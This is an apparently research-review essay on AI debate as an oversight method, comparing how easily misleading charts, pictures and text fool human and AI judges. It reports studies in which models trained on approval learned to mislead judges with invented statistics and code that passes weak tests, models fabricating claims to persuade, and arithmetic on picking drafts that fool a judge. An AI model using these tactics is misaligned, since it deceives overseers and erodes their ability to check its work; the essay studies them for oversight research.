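Making evidence easier to check does not necessarily make people's judgements more accurate. In *HANSEL* (2026), people rated a web agent's answers as much easier to verify when they could open the pages it had used with the relevant passages highlighted. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with highlighted evidence and links to the agent's full record, and tested this design on 12 new people. Accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 without it. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this confidence. They had based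 the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely reported as met still received one.

Someone else can write the checklist before the agent starts, which is one advantage over a map of the agent's reasoning. A hospital manager could put "Compare with clinics that sent no reminders" on the list before asking the agent whether the reminders work. The agent would then have to leave that item blank or make a claim about those clinics, which the manager could check against their figures.

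## Whether an opponent can expose a misleading picture

A manager has to think of the other clinics before putting them on a checklist. A debate opponent gains by bringing those clinics up, but it first has to notice the flaw, and its correction then has to undo an impression the judge may already have formed.

### Pixels that a debater cannot fake

The first debate experiment used pictures. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) trained a small neural network to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its inked pixels, chosen at random. This judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two AI debaters then saw the whole digit, and one claimed the correct answer while the other claimed a wrong one. They took turns revealing inked pixels until the judge had six, and the judge picked whichever of the two claims fitted them better. It was now right for 88.9 per cent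 of the images, even though the dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits and an image counted as lost if any of them won. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

Part of the gain came from making the liar commit to one number at the start. When the judge could choose any of the ten numbers, and every wrong choice counted as a win for the liar, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4 per cent. A liar who has not committed can wait to see which wrong number the revealed pixels suit. A system that shows a chart without stating a conclusion can likewise wait to see which false conclusion the evidence suits.

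The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The best evidence that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but debaters were allowed to reveal only inked pixels. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. An opponent in the hospital case would have the same difficulty if it could comment only on the chart shown to the judge, because the chart leaves out the clinics that sent no reminders.

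Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Only the debaters saw the photograph. They could talk, draw rectangles that the judge saw on a blank background, and reveal one pixel each. In one example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. The argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

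One pixel is enough because a debater can answer a false claim about a pixel's colour by revealing that pixel and winning at once, so staying silent amounts to agreeing. The researchers found lying extremely difficult once the debaters knew how to play, but they played the game only informally and reported no counts.

A pixel is good evidence because neither debater made the photograph. Debaters can choose an unrepresentative pixel, but they can't change its colour. Irving and colleagues write that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot be a lie, and that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. But a debater draws the chart, so pointing to a tall bar proves only that the debater drew it that way. For a chart, the equivalent of a pixel is an entry in the hospital's own records, which the judge can look up.

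Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tried debates about images without this safeguard. Two AI models saw an image and argued about it in text. The judge was a language model that could not process images, so it had only their arguments and descriptions. On its own, each of the four models in the study was right on 30.7 to 55.0 per cent of the questions on which it disagreed with another model. The judge was right 46.5 to 59.9 per cent of the time after consulting one model, and 58.6 to 60.5 per cent after a debate.

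Debate therefore helped most with the weakest model and hardly improved on consultancy with the strongest. The models defended only answers they had chosen themselves, so the experiment shows how debate handles honest mistakes. A model that invented a detail of the image would be harder to expose, since the opponent could contradict it but could not reveal any pixels.

### A debate over two bars

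Suppose a system argues that a new timetable has greatly increased the number of patients a clinic sees. The daily average has gone from 50 to 52, and the system draws the two figures as bars on an axis that starts at 48, so the second bar is twice as tall as the first. An opponent could reply as follows:

1. It asks for the table behind the chart, which gives 50 and 52.
2. It redraws the bars from zero. If the first bar is now 50 millimetres tall, the second is 52.
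3. It states the difference in a sentence: two more patients a day, an increase of 4 per cent.

The table serves the same purpose as the revealed pixel, provided that it comes from the clinic's records and not from the system that drew the chart. The sentence then makes a specific claim that the system can accept or deny. The system might accept the number but reply, perhaps fairly, that two extra patients a day matter to a small clinic and that an axis starting at zero hides them.

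The argument is now about whether 4 per cent is a lot, which neither drawing can settle. The opponent could point out that the daily average ranged from 47 to 54 during the previous year, when the timetable did not change. If the judge accepts this, it is a much better reason to reject the claim than the shape of the bars.

It is less clear that the judge will stop being influenced by the original chart. Tonglet and colleagues tested six ways to keep AI models from being misled by charts, and the two they found effective both removed the misleading chart. The model either answered from a table alone or saw a redrawn chart instead. Redrawing produced significant gains for two of the three models and did not significantly reduce accuracy on sound charts. The other four remedies, such as a warning about the trick or a table beside the chart, left the original in view.

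People may not react as these models did, but there is similar reason for caution with them. In the experiment by Ritchie and colleagues, seeing the same bars on a full axis helped people only when the two views came in a particular order. A debate rule could require a corrected chart to replace the original after a successful challenge, so that the judge does not have both on the screen when deciding.

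To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues let a debater win by refuting only one of the opponent's points. They worry that a judge may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after a weaker point from the same debater has been refuted. A striking chart could have this effect even if the opponent has refuted the sentence beside it. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to penalise misleading behaviour once the other side has exposed it. Charts of true data need such a rule because the opponent has no false figure to point to.

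### The cost of a rebuttal

If the system had written that patient numbers "have soared", the opponent could have quoted the word and added that the numbers rose from 50 to 52. That rebuttal takes one sentence, and the judge can follow it without learning anything about charts. Rebutting the bars takes a table, a second drawing and an explanation of why the first one misled. This kind of exaggeration is therefore easier to correct in text.

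How hard it is to expose a misleading diagram in a proof depends on the flaw. One accurate drawing is enough to refute the false proof that every triangle has two equal sides. To expose the same error in a written version, an opponent would need to explain which point lies between which others, and many judges would sketch the triangle anyway. But if a diagram is merely unrepresentative, the opponent has to find a counterexample and convince the judge that it fits the premises.

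An opponent can answer an illustrative photograph in a few words, by saying that a picture of a clinic has no bearing on whether the reminders work. But the remark may not remove whatever feeling of truth the photograph has added.

Most of this work falls on the judge, because an AI system can redraw a chart in seconds but the judge still has to look at it. Irving and colleagues explain how a debate can keep the judge's work small even when the claim is very large. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are in a range of about a million, and Bob thinks she is lying. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether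 it is prime.

The same method would work on a map with a million dots, one for each patient, if Alice miscounted the red ones. Bob could point to the half of the map with the wrong count, then to the quarter, and so on until a single dot remained. Size therefore does not prevent Bob from exposing an error in either form, as long as the judge can check the last dot or number against something that neither debater controls. The method does not help if the dots are correct but the map omits something the judge needs, such as each region's population.

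Long exchanges may also be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI models judged answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with each answer and why. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic made the judge 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong answer than in consultancy, while the judge rejected right answers about as often. The critic therefore helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones and did not just make it more cautious. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

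In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and debate did not help. The judges in those pairings also checked the answers less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as testimony. A human judge could make the same mistake with a redrawn chart by assuming the second picture must be the accurate one. An opponent with a false case can redraw a sound chart misleadingly, so the judge has to check both charts against the underlying data.

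### Text debates with human judges

An opponent can help human judges when all the arguments are in text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy, they judged the truth of claims such as "Homemade cloth masks are less effective than proper surgical ones". GPT-4o wrote the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

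The flat average for consultancy combines large changes in opposite directions. The next table separates sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer from those where it argued for the wrong one, with percentages calculated from the study's published breakdown.

| What the judge heard | Favoured the wrong answer before | Favoured the wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 39% | 63% |
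| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 38% | 16% |
| Debate between both sides | 37% | 30% |

An unopposed consultant raised the false acceptance rate by about 23 points when its case was false, and lowered the share of wrong answers by about as much when its case was true. When the wrong side faced an opponent, the share of wrong answers fell by 7 points. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could have been due to chance.

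Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026, using unfamiliar science and technology topics and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debater. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent in the consultancy group. When they combined the verdicts of several people who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

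Combining judges' verdicts could help when people misread a chart in different ways, but much less when a distortion fools most of them in the same way.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the right answer 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it. An organisation that replaced its human judges with AI models could not assume that debate would protect the AI judges in the same way.

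None of these debate experiments varied the medium of the arguments. Irving and colleagues used pixels, and the experiments with human judges used text, but their tasks and judges differ too much for a comparison. A direct test would present the same false claims to four groups of judges, as either charts or paragraphs, with or without an opponent. If an opponent lowered the rate at which judges accepted false claims by 30 percentage points with paragraphs and by 10 with charts, charts would be more exploitable in debate, even if both were equally misleading without an opponent.

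### AI models as checkers of charts

An opponent can expose a misleading picture only if it notices the trick, and AI models have often missed such tricks. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, drew 800 pairs of charts, with one sound and one misleading version of the same data in each pair, and asked ten models neutral questions about them. Inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models, stretched or flattened proportions those of nine, and cut-off axes those of seven.

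Newer models read ordinary charts much better than earlier ones. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that the latest models surpassed people on a standard test of chart reading. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to list anything misleading in 2,855 faulty charts and 285 corrected ones. All three named the actual fault inconsistently, although Claude did best. They also reported nonexistent faults in the corrected charts: 250 from Claude, 418 from GPT-5.2 and 625 from Gemini, which averaged more than two per chart. The most common complaint across the models was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste.

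False alarms in a debate take up the judge's time, and if an opponent objects to every chart, its objections don't help the judge tell sound charts from misleading ones.

Detection is harder when the flaw is in the reasoning. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gave 16 models 2,336 of the pandemic posts that Lisnic and colleagues had collected, half of them misleading, and asked whether each chart misled. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement with the labels, the models scored from 0.04 to 0.23 in one version of the test, with GPT-5.4 highest. If a model wrongly flagged sound posts as often as it missed misleading ones, a score of 0.23 would mean about 62 correct verdicts in 100.

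That result probably understates what an AI opponent could do. Whether a post is misleading is often debatable, so some disagreements with the labels may be reasonable. Models have also improved since these tests, and a debater is given a specific claim to attack and rewarded for finding its weak point. But an opponent that recognises a cut-off axis may still not know that other clinics improved without reminders, unless it can search the hospital's records.

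A person and a model can help each other when they make different mistakes. In the tests that Tonglet and colleagues compiled, AI models correctly answered 35.5 per cent of the questions about charts with double axes, more than twice the human score. The models scored only 7.4 per cent on charts that show values as areas, which people read well. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures will have changed, but a judge gains most from a checker that catches the distortions people tend to miss.

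A judge who asks an AI model for a second opinion also needs to know whether the model has used the picture. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested this by editing images. If a written argument said that a bar stood at 40 when it stood at 30, the researchers would redraw the bar at 40, leave the text alone, and see whether the model's verdict changed. Their score is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change when the image is only saved again in another form. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score of the nine models, 0.70, while Llama 3.2 Vision scored about zero.

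But a model that used the image can still score low, because it may have read the original correctly and then missed the edit. On a small set of science questions, Llama scored zero even though it told the true argument from the false one every time with the unedited image. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend always reporting accuracy on unedited images alongside the score. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 87 per cent on that test.

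The order in which a model examines the evidence can also affect its accuracy. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, asked a model to write down what it saw in each image before considering the claims made about it. Without further training, this raised its accuracy by 3.8 points at judging edited images and by 1.7 points on problems that required reasoning about images. A human judge could similarly write down what a chart shows before reading the system's argument. This might help, since people in Guo and colleagues' experiment who rated images first believed the false headlines slightly less.

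### Animations and slides in court

Lawyers have long faced opponents who use pictures, and jurors resemble the judges in a debate because they hear both sides and usually know less than the experts who testify. In the experiment reported in *Technology On Trial*, 238 mock jurors read the evidence of eight witnesses in a fictitious murder case and then heard the defendant's account. They were more likely to acquit when a computer animation illustrated his account than when they saw a still picture or no visual aid. The defendant's words were available in every version, so the animation made his side more persuasive. The result does not show that the jurors made more mistakes, since a fictitious case need not have a true answer.

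Such an exhibit could mislead jurors by increasing hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was. The University of Illinois describes a study of 117 students in which animated reconstructions could double this bias. Jurors who watch two cars approach each other may feel that the driver should have seen the crash coming. An opposing lawyer can point out that the driver did not have the jurors' view of the road, but having watched the crash from that view may still influence them.

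Norris (2013), reviewing research on animated evidence, reports that an animation improved jurors' accuracy when it matched the physical evidence, and that the viewing angle could change whom people blamed. An animation can therefore match every measurement and still favour one side, as a chart with a cut-off axis can. It can also look precise when the facts behind it are wrong. Norris's example is an animated sequence from the trial over Meredith Kercher's murder. The successful appeal of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito called the sequence into question because it relied on flawed forensic evidence.

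In *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors' Legal Judgments*, Park and Lee (2020) found that people held a defendant more liable when they saw visual evidence, even though they could distinguish pictures that only illustrated a claim from pictures that supported it. Reminding a judge that a picture is only an illustration may therefore not cancel its effect.

None of these results shows what happens when both sides use pictures. In the murder experiment, only the defendant had an animation. A competing animation from the prosecutor might have cancelled its advantage, but jurors would still have needed some evidence that neither side had drawn to judge which animation was accurate. In *State v. Murtha*, which The Jury Expert describes, the defence exhibit included such evidence. Its animation froze when a suspect's car could have been heading straight for the viewer,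 then shifted to the position of a dashboard camera, whose video showed the car driving away. Jurors could compare what Murtha thought he saw with what the camera recorded.

The prosecutor had objected that the animation was argumentative and inaccurate. The trial judge watched it several times, found it a fair depiction of what Murtha thought he saw, and let the jury see it with an instruction limiting its use. Objections can also come too late to affect the jury's verdict. *Manipulating Juries with PowerPoint* (Schneier, 2014) describes a case in which prosecutors showed jurors slides with the word "GUILTY" on them three times, along with photographs to which the prosecutors had added captions. In 2012 the Washington Supreme Court threw out the convictions and called the captions "the equivalent of unadmitted evidence".

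Courts therefore don't rely on rebuttal alone, since lawyers can also try to keep an exhibit from the jury. Buhl and colleagues suggest something similar for AI debate, where debaters could block questions likely to trigger a bias. A judge who looks at a chart to decide whether to exclude it has already seen it, so someone other than the debate's judge would have to rule on each objection to a chart, as the trial judge did for the jury in *Murtha*.

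## What training on human approval adds

Most of the experiments described so far used misleading charts, heat maps or sentences that had not been selected for having fooled earlier judges. A system trained on human approval can learn from which outputs misled them.

### Choosing among several drafts

Suppose a judge accepts 20 per cent of the false arguments a system writes, and the judge's verdicts on different drafts are independent. If the system writes five drafts, the chance that the judge would accept at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A system that can predict which draft the judge would accept can show only that one, and the judge will then accept its wrong answers 67 per cent of the time. If the judge accepts 40 per cent of false arguments, the figure is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. With 20 drafts, both figures exceed 98 per cent, so a form of argument that was half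 as likely to fool the judge on a single draft would offer almost no extra protection.

Real drafts are not independent, because a judge who knows the answer will reject all of them. Suppose the 20 per cent is an average over two equally common kinds of question, and the judge never accepts a false argument on one kind but accepts 40 per cent on the other. At least one of five drafts then succeeds on 46 per cent of questions instead of 67. The system also cannot always predict which draft will succeed. If it can spot a winning draft on only half of the questions and picks at random on the rest, the 67 per cent falls to 44. With both limits, the figure is 33 per cent.

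How much the drafts vary therefore matters when comparing pictures with words. If a judge accepts 40 per cent of false charts, but all the charts for a given claim succeed or fail together, extra drafts leave the rate at 40 per cent. If the same judge accepts 20 per cent of false paragraphs, and the paragraphs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of five drafts is accepted is 67 per cent. An experiment with one chart and one paragraph per claim would find charts more exploitable, even though paragraphs are more exploitable with five drafts.

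Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations about British political issues to train a model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The persuading system then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With two openly available models, this added 2.3 points to the shift in opinion on a 100-point scale. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

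These gains are far smaller than the arithmetic might suggest, although they measure shifts in opinion rather than acceptance rates. The researchers also selected only among replies written under the same instructions, and they expect selecting across different instructions to work better. Among the open models, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

### Text trained to win approval

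Training can go further than selection because it changes the drafts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects human judges. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

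| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reward for programs imitated the way the students checked them, which was usually with two or three simple tests. Training hardly changed how often the models were right. The rise in false acceptance is close to what a system would gain by writing two independent drafts and always submitting whichever one the judge would accept. That would give false acceptance rates of 65, 72 and 50 per cent.

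Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through an argument, which revealed that it was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the statistics and quotations it invented were more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote. The students were still careful, since they spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests.

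Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of them no longer contained the information needed to answer the question, and the model that supplied the reward was never given the passages. The system could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell.

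Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges with too little time to check a long article.

The critique leaves much less reason to think that ordinary training produces such deceptive models. But Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the measurements on people, so the critique does not overturn the finding that people in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers. This finding is more relevant to exploitability because it shows how far a system can raise a judge's false acceptance rate when it is rewarded for plausibility and has little chance of being right.

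In a later experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small language models acted as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and were rewarded almost entirely for convincing a juror, rather than for being truthful. When the juror began with a strong doubt, training increased the models' invented claims from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward gave the models no reason to prefer them. Penalizing dishonest methods, combined with guidance and examples of honest persuasion, gave a better balance between honesty and persuasiveness. The juror was another AI model, so the experiment does not show how many of the invented claims a person would have believed.

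### Persuading people in conversation

AI systems already persuade people well without special training for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared commercial models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's policy views by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since practised against it. Much of the persuasiveness of AI text therefore seems to come from its volume, which a judge could limit.

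Policy questions have no answer key, so a change of opinion is not necessarily an error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used science and logic questions with known answers. People discussed five questions with an AI assistant that tried to persuade them of an answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one with a record of being right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48 and 38 per cent respectively, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. People judging answers that nobody can yet check also lack this feedback. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when people already felt very confident.

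Persuasion also seems to depend on people paying attention to the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant that covertly promoted a position for two months barely changed people's opinions, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. This is possibly because people seldom came across the covert persuasion. When a judge asks a system to defend its answer, the situation is much closer to the open conversation.

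### Altered pixels

Researchers have also optimised pictures to mislead, though mostly to mislead machines. An adversarial image is a photograph with small pixel changes calculated to make a neural network name the wrong object. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people such images for about a fifteenth of a second. Of 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate with the altered photographs than with the originals. People with unlimited time generally saw the right animal.

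In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues estimated the increase in errors under brief viewing at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently using the same 38 participants. They then showed other people two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" about 3 to 7 points more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. With the smallest alterations, they chose it 52 per cent of the time in one experiment, while a neural network not used to design the alterations selected it 85.3 per cent of the time.

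Even this modest agreement between people and machines may not extend to every kind of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement on other images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the answer choices people were given.

Biasing how people name objects by a few points is very different from making them believe a false argument. People had to pick the more cat-like of two versions of the same photograph, even if neither looked like a cat. Someone who makes that choice between two pictures of an omelette does not believe that an omelette is a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what an altered photograph showed, people made few mistakes. Similarly, a hospital manager will still read 12.1 as 12.1 after small changes to a chart's pixels, and the false conclusion about reminders depends on an inference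 that those changes do not affect.

The effect might matter more when the disputed answer depends on how something looks, such as whether an X-ray shows a faint shadow. Both teams also mention that a politician could be made to look more or less trustworthy, but they tested neither case. A bias of 2 points could tip a judge who is almost evenly divided, but it would add little to the false acceptance rate on most questions.

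### Images made or ranked to persuade

Other researchers have begun to collect the data a system would need to optimise whole pictures. In *PVP*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 28,454 images, some generated by AI and others found by web search, meant to encourage behaviour such as not smoking. Four people rated each image from 0 to 10 for how strongly it motivated them. The researchers used these ratings to build a program that predicts an image's score for a particular viewer from that viewer's personality and values. They then used the program to assess image generators.

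A generator and a predictor are enough to select among drafts. But the ratings are people's own reports of their motivation, and nobody checked whether their behaviour changed. Kim and colleagues defend self-reports as a common and useful proxy, since tracking behaviour for 596 messages would have been impractical. The ratings also seem to depend heavily on the advice itself. Images for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, while images for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. A high score may therefore mean that people already agreed with the message.

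Research on text gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared AI models and conversation styles. The ones people reported learning the most from also changed attitudes the most, but they were not the ones that led people to act.

Two further papers rely on people's impressions of images. In *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (2025), participants rated the persuasiveness of an image as low or high. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), three people compared original images with edited versions, and for 131 of 175 pairs the majority judged that the edit had changed persuasiveness in the intended direction. This shows that software can change how persuasive people judge an image to be, but not that the image changed what anyone believed.

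*Visual Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect because it had people choose between images. They were substantially more likely to pick software-optimised images than the originals. The benefit of repeated optimisation was less clear, since only one of the three methods significantly outperformed a single round of editing. However, choosing a more attractive image is not a mistake, so the experiment does not measure false acceptance either.

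### Text and images compared

| Work | What the system optimised | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Text, for predicted approval | Accepted or rejected answers | 18 to 24 points more wrong answers accepted |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Text, for predicted change of opinion | Reported their views on policy | 0.6 to 2.3 points more change |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Photographs, to mislead neural networks | Chose which image looked more like an object | About 3 to 7 points above chance |
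| *Visual Persuasion* | Images, to be chosen | Chose between images | Optimised images chosen more often than originals |

Only the first row measures how often judges accept wrong answers after a system has learned what they approve. Researchers have therefore shown that a system can be optimised to deceive human judges with text, under flawed training conditions, but they have not run the same experiment with charts or diagrams. This gap gives no reason to think that such training would fail with pictures. Misleading charts made by AI raised readers' errors by 16 points, even though nobody had selected them for having fooled earlier readers.

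A shortage of data does not explain the gap. Kim and colleagues collected about 114,000 ratings, four per image, which is twice the number of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their predictor in 2025. But the image data lack a set of claims known to be true or false, with a record of which ones people believed.

The same rules might also affect text and charts differently. The trained text was convincing partly because it included invented evidence. A rule requiring every number and quotation to come from records that the judge can inspect would prevent this. But a chart drawn from those records could still have a cut-off axis, and either form could still leave out the clinics that sent no reminders. Training under such a rule might therefore add more to the persuasiveness of charts than of text, but nobody has tried it.

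A system that can choose between a chart and a paragraph has a further advantage, because a judge may reject them for different reasons. If the judge accepts 20 per cent of charts and 20 per cent of paragraphs that support wrong answers, and the two verdicts are independent, at least one form would succeed for 36 per cent of wrong answers. An organisation could remove this advantage by choosing the form before the system starts.
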